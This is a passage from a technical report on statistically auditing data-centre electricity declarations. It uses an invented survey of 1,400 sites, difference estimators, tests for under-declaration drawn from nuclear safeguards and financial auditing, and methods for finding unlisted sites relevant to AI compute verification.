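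At each selected site, inspectors add the electricity recorded by the utility's meters to the electricity the site generated, then subtract any it supplied to others. A site that bought 95 gigawatt-hours (GWh, a thousandth of a TWh), generated 12 GWh with gas turbines and supplied 3 GWh to a neighbouring office has an audited value of 104 GWh.

Utility bills are harder for an operator to alter than its own records, and CBECS shows that a government can collect them on a large scale. For the 2018 survey, EIA received supplier data for 5,581 of 6,789 electricity cases, or 82%. Collection took until October 2020, so a national estimate that depends on utilities' replies may come out almost two years after the year it describes. In a survey of about a hundred sites, staff could follow up each missing bill.

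If inspectors audit 40 sites in the take-all stratum and draw 68 of the remaining 1,360 by lottery, the difference estimator becomes

national total = Σ₄₀ yᵢ + Σ₁₃₆₀ ŷᵢ + (1,360/68) × Σ₆₈ eᵢ

The first sum is the audited electricity use of the 40 largest sites, and the second is the predicted use of all the others. The last term corrects that prediction with the residuals from the 68 audits, each multiplied by 20.

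### An invented survey of 1,400 sites

The numbers below are invented, but they add up to a national total close to Berkeley Lab's. The 40 largest sites together use 60 TWh a year, an average load of about 170 MW each. The other 1,360 sites use an average of 100 GWh a year each, with a standard deviation of 150 GWh, and 136 TWh together. The true total is therefore 196 TWh.

Auditing all 40 of the largest sites takes more than a third of the 108 audits, but those sites use 31% of the electricity. Because inspectors measure every one of them, they add nothing to the sampling error. If inspectors instead drew 108 sites by lottery from the whole list, the standard error would be at least 36 TWh, and that is if the 40 largest sites were all the same size. With the take-all stratum and no other information, it is

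1,360 × (150/√68) × √(1 − 68/1,360) ≈ 24,100 GWh, or 24 TWh

With auxiliary data, the spread of the residuals replaces the 150 GWh. If satellite predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with actual use, the residuals have a spread of 150 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 90 GWh. If declared values serve as the predictions and miss the audited values by 15 GWh on average, the spread is 15 GWh. (This is the root mean square, the square root of the average squared error.)

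| Auxiliary data | Spread of residuals | Standard error | 95% interval around 196 TWh | Smaller sites to audit for a standard error of 2.4 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 GWh | 24 TWh | 149 to 243 TWh | 1,143 |
| Satellite predictions | 90 GWh | 14.5 TWh | 168 to 224 TWh | 890 |
| Declared values | 15 GWh | 2.4 TWh | 191 to 201 TWh | 68 |

Suppose the operators of the 1,360 smaller sites declared 132 TWh in total, and the 68 audited sites used 3 GWh more on average than they had declared. The correction is 1,360 × 3 GWh, or about 4 TWh. The estimate is then 136 TWh for the smaller sites and 196 TWh for the country, with a standard error of 2.4 TWh.

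The correlation of 0.8 is a guess, because nobody appears to have compared satellite predictions with meter readings at many data centres. A typical error of 50% at each site would produce roughly this correlation. If the typical error were about 33%, as it might be for large AI sites, the standard error would fall to 9.6 TWh, but smaller sites are harder to judge by satellite.

The Harvard-led team's model for missing capacities gives some idea of how far the correlation could vary. It predicts a site's capacity from its floor area, climate and grid region. It explained 81% of the variance in capacity between sites in the most favourable test in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, but only 28% when tested on climates left out of the fitting. In the invented survey, those figures would mean standard errors of 10.6 and 20.5 TWh. The comparison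 is rough because annual electricity use is harder to predict than capacity, while the invented sites differ more in size than hyperscale buildings do, which makes their use easier to predict.

### Declared values as auxiliary data

Honest declarations are much better auxiliary data than satellite images, because the operator can read the site's consumption from a meter, while images show only its capacity. Adding satellite predictions to honest declarations would hardly improve the estimate unless operators often made mistakes visible from above, such as leaving out a building.

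The difference estimator works even if the declarations it uses as predictions are wrong. Suppose every operator declares 20% less than it used, on top of the ordinary mistakes. The average residual at the smaller sites is then 20 GWh, and the correction adds about 27 TWh, the amount missing from the declarations. The standard error rises from 2.4 to 5.4 TWh, still far below the 14.5 TWh with satellite predictions. Declarations would be no more useful than satellite predictions only if they were off by 90 GWh, nearly the whole consumption of an average site.

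Outsiders can't use this method because they don't have a declared value for each site. Even company-wide totals for data centres alone are rare. ARI cites a 2024 paper by Masanet and colleagues, who examined 13 major operators of AI data centres. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from that of their other operations, and only Google published figures for its AI hardware.

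EIA is therefore the natural body to run the survey. It would hold a return from every site, and the confidentiality law allows it to use those returns for statistical purposes, such as estimating a national total. But it would need authority to send inspectors to the selected sites or demand their bills.

### Why a few large sites can spoil the margin of error

The calculations above rely on the 95% interval, which can be unreliable when a few sites use much more electricity than the rest. Suppose that 68 of the 1,360 smaller sites use about 754 GWh each and the other 1,292 use about 66 GWh each. The average is still 100 GWh and the spread 150 GWh. A random sample of 68 sites contains 3.4 of the large ones on average, but the number varies between samples.

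If the sample contains only one large site, the inspectors estimate 103 TWh for the group instead of 136. They also underestimate the spread between sites, because they have seen only one of the large sites that cause it. They calculate a standard error of 13.4 TWh and a 95% interval of 77 to 129 TWh, which excludes the true total. If the sample contains no large site, they estimate 89 TWh and calculate a standard error of zero.

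Over all possible samples, the 95% interval contains the true total only 86% of the time. It lies entirely below the true total in 13% of samples and entirely above it in about 0.5%. It falls below more often because a sample with few large sites gives a low estimate and a narrow interval, while one with many gives a high estimate and a wide interval.

The remedy is to sort the sites by expected size before the draw and sample the larger ones more heavily. For a fixed number of audits, the best division is

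audits in a group = total audits × (sites in the group × spread in the group) / (the same product, summed over all groups)

In another version of the invented population, 340 sites average 295 GWh with a spread of 193 GWh, and the other 1,020 average 35 GWh with a spread of 25 GWh. The overall average and spread are still 100 and 150 GWh. The formula assigns 49 audits to the larger sites and 19 to the smaller ones. Without any predictions, the standard error is 10.4 TWh, compared with 24 TWh for a single lottery.

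That assumes the designers sorted every site correctly. Each audited site in the group of smaller sites counts about 54 times, so if a 750 GWh site were misplaced there and drawn for audit, the estimate would rise by about 38 TWh. The designers should therefore place a site in the group of larger sites if any source suggests that it is large. Two to four groups are probably enough for 68 audits. In the simulations of Alaskan forests, the calculated margin became unreliable when a small sample was divided into too many groups.

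Using declared values reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because mistakes can be even more unevenly distributed than electricity use. Suppose that 1,346 of the smaller sites declare exactly the right figure, while 14 each leave out a building that used 148 GWh. The root-mean-square error is still 15 GWh, and the declared total is about 2 TWh too low. In 49% of lotteries, the sample of 68 contains none of the 14. All the residuals are then zero, so the estimate equals the declared total and the calculated standard error is zero.

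Inspectors who find no errors in 68 returns should not report a margin of zero. Even if 4% of all sites had errors, a sample of that size would include none of those sites about 6% of the time. Inspectors could instead calculate the margin from errors found in previous years, or state how many undetected errors would be consistent with finding none in the sample.

### What satellites are still good for

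When the survey has declared values, satellite images are more useful for planning it than for the final calculation. Analysts can search the images for sites missing from EIA's list, which helps complete the sampling frame. The images also help sort sites into size groups without relying on operators' own reports. Sorting needs less accuracy than prediction. An estimate 40% too low is a poor substitute for a meter reading, but it will still put most 100 MW sites in the right group.

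Images can also reveal mismatches. A site that declares an average load of 10 MW but has cooling for 150 MW may be half-built or nearly idle, or its return may be wrong. Inspectors will want to visit such sites, but they have to keep these audits separate from the random sample. Suppose they pick 20 suspicious sites among the smaller ones and find that each used 50 GWh more than it declared, while the average difference at the 68 random sites is 3 GWh. Pooling all 88 results would raise the average to 13.7 GWh and the correction from 4 TWh to 18.6 TWh, because the large differences at the suspicious sites would be extrapolated to hundreds of ordinary ones.

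To avoid this, the designers can look for sites with mismatches before the lottery and move them into the take-all stratum, where each site counts only for itself. In the invented survey, this would raise the number of audits from 108 to 128, or the designers could keep it at 108 by drawing fewer of the remaining sites at random.

### When reading every meter would be better

One objection to sampling is that there are only 1,400 data centres, and every one on the grid already has a meter and a bill. If utilities sent EIA the annual consumption of each data centre they supply, a computer could add up the figures in seconds with no sampling error, whereas the invented survey requires 108 audits and has a margin of error of 5 TWh.

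For electricity from the grid, this objection is largely right, provided the utilities know which of their customers are data centres. Their reports don't currently list data centres separately. According to EIA, suppliers may classify customers by price category or by how much energy they use, so a large data centre may count as an industrial customer. Dominion's figure of 28% shows that a utility with many data centres can identify them when it has a reason to, and the new federal law would require utilities generally to report separate figures.

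But a sum of bills would have missed Colossus 2, which was running entirely on gas turbines in May 2026. A census would also need readings from generator meters, which usually belong to the operator or its supplier. Smaller data centres may share a meter with offices in the same building. If bills for 18% of the electricity were missing because of non-replies, as they were for 18% of the cases in CBECS, someone would have to estimate about 35 TWh of the invented total.

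EIA's proposed form is another kind of census, in which operators supply the figures. The 12,200 hours of operators' time would cost about $1.16 million, according to Voltgrid News. At 160 hours each, the 108 audits would take inspectors about 17,300 hours, so a sample of audits is no cheaper than a census by questionnaire. A regulator that only wanted a rough total from honest operators could skip the audits.

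The audits check whether the operators' answers are right. A census of declarations has no sampling error, but it includes any errors the operators made, and collecting more returns doesn't reveal them. The two methods work best together, with the census supplying the declared values and the random audits measuring how far their sum is from the truth. If EIA also had bills for every site, inspectors could use those as the predictions and visit sites mainly to look for generators, shared meters and missing buildings. They would probably need fewer visits, because the residuals would be smaller.

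Samples can also provide figures between censuses. EIA already does this with utilities. A sample of them reports electricity sales every month on Form 861M, and all of them report once a year, according to a notice in the Federal Register. A monthly panel of data centres could use each site's last annual return as its predicted value. Monthly figures would be useful while the industry is growing so fast, although the predictions would get worse as new buildings opened during the year.

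Satellite-assisted sampling is most useful where a government has neither returns nor bills for every site but can still arrange a limited number of visits. Satellite predictions would then be the main auxiliary data. With the invented numbers, 108 visits would give the total to within about 28 TWh, or 14%. That would be precise enough to detect a 50% error in a national figure, but not a 10% error.

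## Can the estimate show that a declared total is false?

The estimate can show that a declared total is false if many operators each under-declare slightly. A random sample of sites will usually miss a small number of operators who each hide a lot, unless inspectors also consider how much could be hidden at each site.

Estimating a total and testing a declaration use the same audits. For the test, a checker calculates the estimated discrepancy:

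estimated discrepancy = Σₛ (yᵢ − dᵢ) / πᵢ

Here yᵢ is the audited value of site i, dᵢ is its declared value, and πᵢ is its chance of selection. A positive result means operators used more electricity than they declared. The expression is the correction term of the difference estimator, with declared values as the predictions.

### How often the test is right

Honest mistakes rarely cancel exactly in a random sample, even if they cancel across the country. The checker therefore divides the estimated discrepancy by its standard error and rejects the declared total only if the result is above a threshold. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning the checker would reject a correct total in one sample out of twenty. The test is one-sided because the checker is looking only for under-declaration.

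In the invented survey, inspectors audit 68 of the 1,360 smaller sites, and the standard error is 2.4 TWh if declarations differ from the audited values by about 15 GWh. The checker therefore rejects the declared total if the estimated discrepancy is above 4.0 TWh. In the earlier example, audited sites used an average of 3 GWh more than declared, so the estimated discrepancy is 4.1 TWh, just enough to reject the total.

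The power of a test is its chance of detecting a discrepancy of a given size:

power = Φ(true discrepancy / standard error − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. If the smaller sites under-declare by 5 GWh on average, with the same spread of residuals, 6.8 TWh is missing, or 5% of what they use. The power is Φ(6.8/2.4 − 1.645), or about 88%.

That result depends on having a declared value for every audited site. A checker who knew only the industry's declared total would have to compare it with the estimate based on satellite predictions, which has a standard error of 14.5 TWh. The statistical power would then be 12%.

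A 5% false-alarm rate is also too high for some purposes. If a regulator tested 20 honest companies separately, it would have a 64% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one total. Raising the threshold to 3 standard errors cuts the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per test, but the chance of detecting the missing 6.8 TWh falls from 88% to 43%.

### When a few sites hide a lot

Now suppose that ten sites hide the same 6.8 TWh between them. Each uses 750 GWh and declares 70, while the other operators make only honest mistakes that cancel out. The chance that a sample of 68 contains none of the ten is

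(1,292/1,360) × (1,291/1,359) × … × (1,283/1,351) ≈ 0.60

In samples that contain none of the ten large residuals, the checker sees only honest mistakes and calculates a standard error of about 2.4 TWh. The true standard error is 9.6 TWh, because those ten residuals raise the spread across all sites from 15 to 60 GWh.

Finding one of the ten is not enough to reject the declared total. Its residual of 680 GWh raises the estimated discrepancy to about 13.6 TWh, but it also raises the calculated standard error to 13.5 TWh, so the ratio of the two is only about 1. The sample usually has to include three of the ten for the checker to reject the total. Over all possible samples, the checker rejects it about 5% of the time, no more often than if everyone had been honest.

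Nuclear inspectors have known about this problem since at least 1987, when the Los Alamos paper *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* warned that falsification itself increases the standard deviation and can make the distribution far from normal. Detection probabilities calculated as if nobody had falsified anything can then be "far too optimistic". In the invented survey, a planner who calculated the probability this way would expect to detect the missing electricity 88% of the time.

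Financial auditors found much the same when errors were rare. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a report by a US National Research Council panel, gives results for simulated accounts in which 1% of items were overstated. The true error should lie above a 95% interval only 2.5% of the time, but it did so 65% of the time with samples of 50 items and 14% of the time with samples of 800.

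### Two tests and the worst case

Inspectors who find a site hiding 680 GWh know that something is wrong without testing the national total. For the same reason, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, uses two kinds of test, one for individual containers and one for the total. Plant operators declare how much material each container holds, and inspectors remeasure a random sample of containers. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes both tests.

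One compares each container's declared and measured contents and raises an alarm if they differ by more than about three standard deviations. The other adds up the differences:

D = N × Σₛ (Oⱼ − Iⱼ) / n

Here Oⱼ is the operator's figure for container j, Iⱼ is the inspector's, n is the number of containers measured and N is the number in the group. The difference statistic D is the estimated discrepancy for a simple lottery, with the opposite sign. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* explains that D is combined with item-by-item tests because it is better at detecting small falsifications.

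The same combination would help with data centres. In the table, inspectors also investigate any site that used at least 45 GWh more than it declared, a threshold set at three times the typical honest mistake. Operators hide 6.8 TWh in each case.

| How operators hide 6.8 TWh | Chance that the test of the total detects it | Chance that a site hiding electricity exceeds the 45 GWh limit in the audits |
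|---|---|---|
| About 5 GWh at each of 1,360 sites | 88% | 23% |
| 68 GWh at each of 100 sites | 57% | 99% |
| 680 GWh at each of 10 sites | 5% | 40% |

IAEA planners assume that a country would choose the pattern of diversion that is hardest to detect. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) define the detection probability as the chance of identifying at least one falsified item if someone has diverted a "significant quantity" of material. They calculate it for diversions ranging from a few nearly empty containers to many with a little missing, and report the lowest value.

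The example is an invented uranium enrichment plant, where a diverter needs 75 kg of uranium-235 from enriched material, or an equivalent amount from other cylinders. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, each of which holds 60 kg. The diverter's best plan is to take 59.8 kg from a single enriched cylinder, with an 8.8% chance of detection, and the rest from depleted uranium, which raises the overall chance of detection to 11.2%. Taking everything from enriched cylinders would mean tampering with a second one. A company with data centres of several sizes could likewise spread its under-declaration across the survey's size groups.

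In the invented survey, hiding the electricity at ten sites is close to the worst case. If it were hidden at fewer sites, each would have to hide more, and sites that large should already be in the take-all stratum. They will be there only if the designers sorted the sites by something other than their declarations, since a site that declares 70 GWh would be classed as small even if it used much more.

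The IAEA also starts with a required detection probability and calculates how many items it must check, as Krieger and Burr describe in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. Inspectors would need about 350 audits instead of 68 to have a 95% chance of auditing at least one of the ten sites.

According to Burr and colleagues, a test of the total can detect a discrepancy 95% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, only if the standard error is no more than the discrepancy divided by 3.3. The invented survey has a standard error of 2.4 TWh, so it can reliably detect an under-declaration of about 8 TWh (3.3 × 2.4) or more, if the under-declaration is widely spread.

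More audits reduce only part of the error. If each inspector's measurement has its own random error, but all of them also share a systematic error, the variance of D is

variance of D = N² × (σ_R²/n + σ_S²)

where σ_R is the typical random error per item and σ_S the typical systematic error. The second term doesn't depend on n. If every inspector counted electricity in a way that made the audited values 1% too high, the smaller sites would seem to be hiding 1.4 TWh, however many of them the inspectors visited.

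### Sampling money instead of invoices

Auditors of company accounts face a similar problem, because most entries are correct and a few may be badly wrong. They also use the difference estimator, but often choose their samples by monetary-unit sampling. The auditor treats an account as a list of individual dollars and selects dollars at regular intervals, so an invoice for $10,000 is ten times as likely to be selected as one for $1,000. The auditor then examines the whole invoice containing each selected dollar and records its error as a share of its stated value.

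According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, Kenneth Stringer, an auditor at Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, began looking for a better method in the late 1950s because an error-free sample gives a standard error of zero. His method replaces the bell curve with a limit on what the sample could have missed. If no invoice can be overstated by more than its stated value and the auditor finds no errors in n selected dollars, then with 95% confidence the overstated share of the account is at most

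1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a sample of 68 dollars with no errors, the limit is 4.3%. When the auditor finds errors, the Stringer bound adds an allowance for them. In simulations, the bound has been at least as reliable as intended, but often so high that an auditor could reject accurate accounts.

This method is designed to find overstatement, so a data-centre survey can't use it unchanged. A site that uses 750 GWh and declares 70 would be less likely to be picked in a draw weighted by declared values than in a simple lottery. Its undeclared use would also be nearly ten times its declared use, which breaks the assumption behind the limit.

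Auditors can't find missing amounts by looking only at what a company recorded. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, suggests checking for unrecorded sales by sampling shipping documents instead of the sales ledger. For data centres, satellite images could serve the same purpose as the shipping documents.

### Using satellite mismatches to choose sites

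Election auditors use a more general version of this idea. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes sampling batches of ballots with probability proportional to the largest error each batch could contain, called its error bound. For a data centre, the error bound is the most electricity it could have used in a year, estimated from its cooling equipment, minus the amount it declared.

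Suppose the 1,360 smaller sites declare about 130 TWh and could have used at most 300 TWh, so together they could be hiding up to 170 TWh. Each of the ten dishonest sites declares 70 GWh but could have used 1,000 GWh, so it could be hiding up to 930 GWh. If inspectors draw sites in proportion to how much each could be hiding, each draw has a 5.5% chance of landing on one of the ten, and 68 draws miss all ten about 2% of the time.

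Operators can't do much to improve these odds by choosing other sites. To hide 6.8 TWh, they need sites with at least that much room, so each draw has at least a 4% chance of selecting one. The chance that all 68 draws miss these sites is at most 6%. If inspectors found nothing hidden at any selected site, the formula auditors use would give a 95% upper limit on the hidden energy of about 7.3 TWh, or 4.3% of 170 TWh.

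This only works if no site can use more electricity than its assumed ceiling and inspectors can tell hidden use from an honest mistake. It also makes the test of the total less reliable. A site with room to hide only 5 GWh would have a 0.2% chance of selection, so if it were selected, its residual would be multiplied by 500. If that site had accidentally declared 15 GWh too much, the estimated discrepancy would fall by 7.5 TWh.

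A compromise is to base half of the 68 audits on the lottery and half on the mismatch:

πᵢ = 34/1,360 + 34 × (room at site i / 170,000 GWh)

Every site then has at least a 2.5% chance of being audited, and no residual is given a weight above 40. Each of the ten dishonest sites has a 21% chance, so inspectors audit at least one of them about 91% of the time, compared with 40% in a simple lottery. If the satellite analysts had put the ceilings of those ten sites 40% too low, the chance of auditing at least one would still be about 75%. However, the standard error is larger. If all sites under-declared by about 5 GWh, it could rise to as much as 3.6 TWh, and the power of the test of the total could fall from 88% to about 60%.

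The estimate stays unbiased as long as the designers calculate every site's chance before the draw and keep a record of it.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, show that well-founded suspicion can greatly improve selection. They set each transaction's chance of selection in proportion to its declared value multiplied by a score, for example from an AI system, that predicts what share of that value is wrong. If the scores were perfect, every audited transaction would give the same estimate of the total error, and the variance would be zero. When the accuracy of the scores is unknown, they recommend selecting by declared value and using the scores only to adjust the estimate. In their simulations, accurate scores greatly reduced the number of audits needed, and the method came to give little or no weight to poor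 ones. Satellite estimates of consumption have hardly been tested against meters, so for now a survey should keep a large random component.

Tax data give a better idea of the trade-off in practice. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, on records of random audits from 2006 to 2014. They simulated choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000:

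| How the simulation chose returns | Unreported tax found | Average error in the estimated national average | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| At random, with higher chances for suspicious returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Always the most suspicious | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |

Weighted random selection found nearly as much unreported tax as always choosing the most suspicious returns, without biasing the estimates. But its estimates varied twice as much as those from a simple random sample. A regulator that mainly wants to find false declarations would probably accept the extra variation, while a statistical agency might not.

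The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already selects chemical plants for inspection in this way. It scores each plant on features such as size, products and time since the last inspection, according to its *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011). It divides each country's uninspected plants into three pools by score and draws 85% of first inspections from the top pool, 10% from the middle and 5% from the bottom. Within each pool, it calculates a selection probability for every plant, so it could select even the least relevant ones.

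The scores have had less effect than OPCW intended. It expected 54% of inspections to be at plants with high scores. According to OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), such plants made up 40% of the inspections planned for 2022 and 22% of the plants available. Nearly all of the increase from 22% to 40% came from dividing the plants into pools. Within a pool, a higher score made little difference, partly because half of each plant's chance of selection depends on how many plants its country has.

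### Operators who know the rules

If inspectors visited every site with a mismatch above 500 GWh, operators would learn to keep their mismatches just below that level. Inspection games are mathematical models of this kind of problem, in which the inspected party chooses how to cheat with the inspector's methods in mind. Analysts use them to look for an inspection scheme that makes honesty the better choice for the inspected party. *Inspection games in arms control*, by Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), traces the models back to 1960s studies of a nuclear test ban.

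In the simplest model in Avenhaus (2004), *Applications of Inspection Games*, a cheat gains d if inspectors miss the violation and loses b if they find it. Honesty pays 0. If β is the chance that inspectors miss the violation, cheating pays less than honesty when

β < b / (b + d)

With a simple lottery, the operator of one dishonest site has a 95% chance of escaping an audit, so the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain to deter cheating. With the mixed design, the chance of escaping is 79%, and a penalty of about four times the gain is enough. A survey can therefore have a good chance of catching at least one of ten dishonest operators and still do little to deter each of them.

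If false alarms harm both sides and the inspector can choose not to inspect, honest behaviour is no longer a stable outcome in the model. An inspector facing only honest operators would do better not to inspect, and the operators would then have a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can solve this by publicly committing to inspect with a false-alarm rate high enough to make honesty worthwhile. A data-centre regulator could publish its selection formula and thresholds and keep only the result of the draw secret.

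Predictable inspections weaken deterrence. Avenhaus calculates that ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. The city's figures were close to this, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. One reason he gives is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before their tickets could be checked.

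### How much error to tolerate

With enough audits, a checker could reject almost any declared total, because honest mistakes almost never cancel exactly. Financial auditors avoid this by setting in advance a tolerable misstatement, which is the largest error that wouldn't make the accounts misleading. In an example from the PCAOB, an account of $1 million has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. If the error estimated from the sample is $10,000, the auditor can be reasonably confident that the account is acceptable. If the estimate is close to $50,000, the risk that the true error exceeds the tolerable amount may be too high.

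For the data-centre survey, suppose the tolerable discrepancy is 5% of consumption, or 6.8 TWh. The estimated discrepancy has to exceed 6.8 + 1.645 × 2.4, or 10.8 TWh, to show that the declared total is off by more than the tolerable amount, and has to be below 6.8 − 1.645 × 2.4, or 2.8 TWh, to show that it is off by less. The earlier estimate of 4.1 TWh is between these thresholds, so it is statistically significant evidence of some under-declaration but doesn't show whether the discrepancy is tolerable.

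A regulator has to decide whether accepting or rejecting a declared total requires stronger evidence. If it accepts every total it can't prove false, it will accept almost any total when it has very few audits. Auditors call the risk of accepting a materially false total the risk of incorrect acceptance, and they choose their sample size to limit it. They also examine every item whose misstatement could exceed the tolerable amount by itself, which is another reason for a take-all stratum.

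Sampling error hardly matters when the rules allow a very wide margin. If electricity declarations had the 30% margin that the EU allows for training compute, the tolerable discrepancy at the smaller sites would be about 41 TWh, and the estimated discrepancy would have to exceed about 45 TWh to show a breach. But a margin for each declaration shouldn't automatically apply to the total. If all 1,360 operators declared 25% too little, none would have broken the rule, but the total would be 34 TWh too low. A regulator could allow a wide margin for each site and a much narrower one for the total.

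### Error or intent

Rejecting the national total doesn't show which unaudited operators were wrong. At an audited site, the gap between the meter reading and the declaration is the evidence, and it needs no statistical test. Across the other sites, the checker knows only that some electricity is probably missing from the declarations. That could justify more audits or a correction to the published total, but not a fine for an operator whose site wasn't audited.

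Even a large gap at an audited site doesn't prove that the operator lied. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* cites a survey of one large accounting firm's audits in which unintentional human error was the most likely cause of misstatements. Errors in the same direction are more suspicious, but they can also be innocent. That report found that mistakes tended to overstate what a company was owed and understate what it owed others. Data-centre operators might all leave out their gas turbines because they misread the same question on the form.

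To establish intent, inspectors have to look at how the operator produced its figure. If the operator's own records showed 750 GWh on the day it declared 70, that suggests intent more strongly than if it had forgotten to count a building. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider whether misstatements come from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or fraud, and notes that fraud ordinarily calls for a broader investigation. A data-centre regulator could broaden its investigation by auditing all of the company's other sites.

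## Can the audited sample be unbiased?

An audited sample gives an unbiased total only if the list of sites is complete, the sites are chosen purely at random, operators admit inspectors to every selected site, and the inspection doesn't change the figure they record. Surveys of data centres in Europe and the United States have so far had incomplete lists, low response or self-selected sites. A regulator with strong legal powers could fix most of these problems, but a right of entry doesn't help when a site is missing from the list.

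The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides each audited value yᵢ by πᵢ, the site's intended chance of selection. Let aᵢ be the actual chance that inspectors obtain a correct figure for site i. Averaged over many lotteries, the error in the estimate is

bias = Σᵤ (aᵢ/πᵢ − 1) × yᵢ

where Σᵤ is the sum over every site in the country, listed or not. The bias is zero if aᵢ equals πᵢ everywhere. An unlisted site has aᵢ = 0, so all its electricity is missing from the estimate. A listed site whose operator would always refuse inspectors also has aᵢ = 0. With the difference estimator, however, its declared value still counts, and only its residual is missing.

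Inspectors calculate the standard error from each site's intended chance of selection and the sites they managed to audit, so it doesn't reflect this bias. More audits reduce the standard error but don't change the bias.

### Sites missing from the list

Epoch AI's database is the most detailed public list of large AI data centres, but it would make a poor sampling frame. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. To estimate the world total, a checker could divide the total for the listed sites by 0.46, but the true figure could be from 58% to 153% of the result.

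The database is not meant to be complete. It leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power.

Governments should be able to compile better lists, but many haven't yet. Texas had no complete mailing list of data-centre operators when state planners were trying to find out how much water the sites use (Martin, 2026, *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*). No EU member state could tell the European Commission exactly how many data centres it had.

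Suppose the invented survey's list of 1,360 smaller sites omits another 68, which use 100 GWh each. The estimate is then 6.8 TWh too low on average. The standard error is still 2.4 TWh, so the 95% interval of 191 to 201 TWh ends about 2 TWh below the true total of 203 TWh.

Most research on finding undeclared data centres concerns treaties that would limit AI development. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones, which look more like ordinary buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. This matters if the total covers only AI rather than all data-centre electricity.

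If the 10 MW limit is right, each missed site could use at most 88 GWh a year, and 100 missed sites could use at most 8.8 TWh. But the checker still has to know how many sites the search missed, and a well-disguised site could be larger than 10 MW.

Hiding a site from the electricity grid is harder, unless its servers are inside a building that already uses a lot of power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a developer that splits a secret training run across many such sites, which it calls "islands", connected by a network. It counts a building as a possible host if its average load is more than five times the island's. A 2 MW island would therefore need a host that uses more than 10 MW on average, and would add less than 20% to that load. The paper excludes declared data centres from the possible hosts, so a sample drawn from a list of data centres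 would never include them.

The same paper calculates how many random inspections would find at least one island with 95% probability within two years. For a simple lottery, the number is roughly

inspections needed = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

where N is the number of possible hosts and k is the number that contain an island. With 10,000 possible hosts, for illustration, inspectors would need about 580 visits if 50 of them contained an island, but about 4,500 if only five did.

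Records of chip sales can limit how much computing is missing from the list, because few companies make advanced AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes comparing declared clusters with the sales records of manufacturers and distributors. The limit is

undeclared electricity ≤ (chips sold − chips at declared sites) × power per chip × 8,760 hours

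Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. A chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kW, so each million chips that nobody can locate could use up to 8.8 TWh a year. This calculation leaves out ordinary servers, so it is an upper limit on only the AI part of the missing electricity.

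### Estimating the missing sites from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many in a second catch have marks. A regulator could use this method, called capture-recapture, with two lists of data centres:

estimated number of sites = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sites on the two lists, and m is the number on both. If a satellite search is equally likely to find listed and unlisted sites, the share of the sites it finds that are on the regulator's list shows how complete that list is.

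Two lists of data centres are unlikely to be independent in this way, because large sites are easier to find by any method. In a hypothetical country with 500 large data centres and 1,100 small ones, the regulator lists 1,400 sites, made up of all the large ones and 900 of the small ones. A satellite search finds 400 large sites and 110 small ones, and 90 of these small sites are on the regulator's list.

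The two lists share 490 sites, so the estimate is 1,400 × 510 / 490, or 1,457. The regulator would conclude that its list omits 57 sites, when it actually omits 200. In this example, estimating large and small sites separately gives the true total of 1,600, with 500 × 400 / 400 = 500 large sites and 900 × 110 / 90 = 1,100 small ones.

This works because the regulator knows that size affects both lists. Deliberate concealment also affects both lists, but the regulator can't sort sites by it. If another 50 sites had no visible cooling equipment and no registration, they would be on neither list, and the estimate would still be 1,600.

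The lists may also share sources, since EIA's staff can read the same news reports and company announcements that Epoch AI uses. The federal register of customers above 50 MW that 商傳媒 describes comes from utilities, so it is more independent, but it excludes small sites and may omit those that generate all their own power. Shared sources usually make the estimate of missing sites too low, so a regulator should treat it as a minimum.

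A better check would be to draw random squares of land and search each one thoroughly, as the National Agricultural Statistics Service does for crops. Every site would then have a known chance of inclusion, whether or not anyone had listed it. The search would be expensive, because the United States has only about one listed data centre for every 7,000 square kilometres. Designers could draw more squares near substations and industrial areas, as long as remote squares kept some chance of selection.

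### Operators that don't answer or refuse entry

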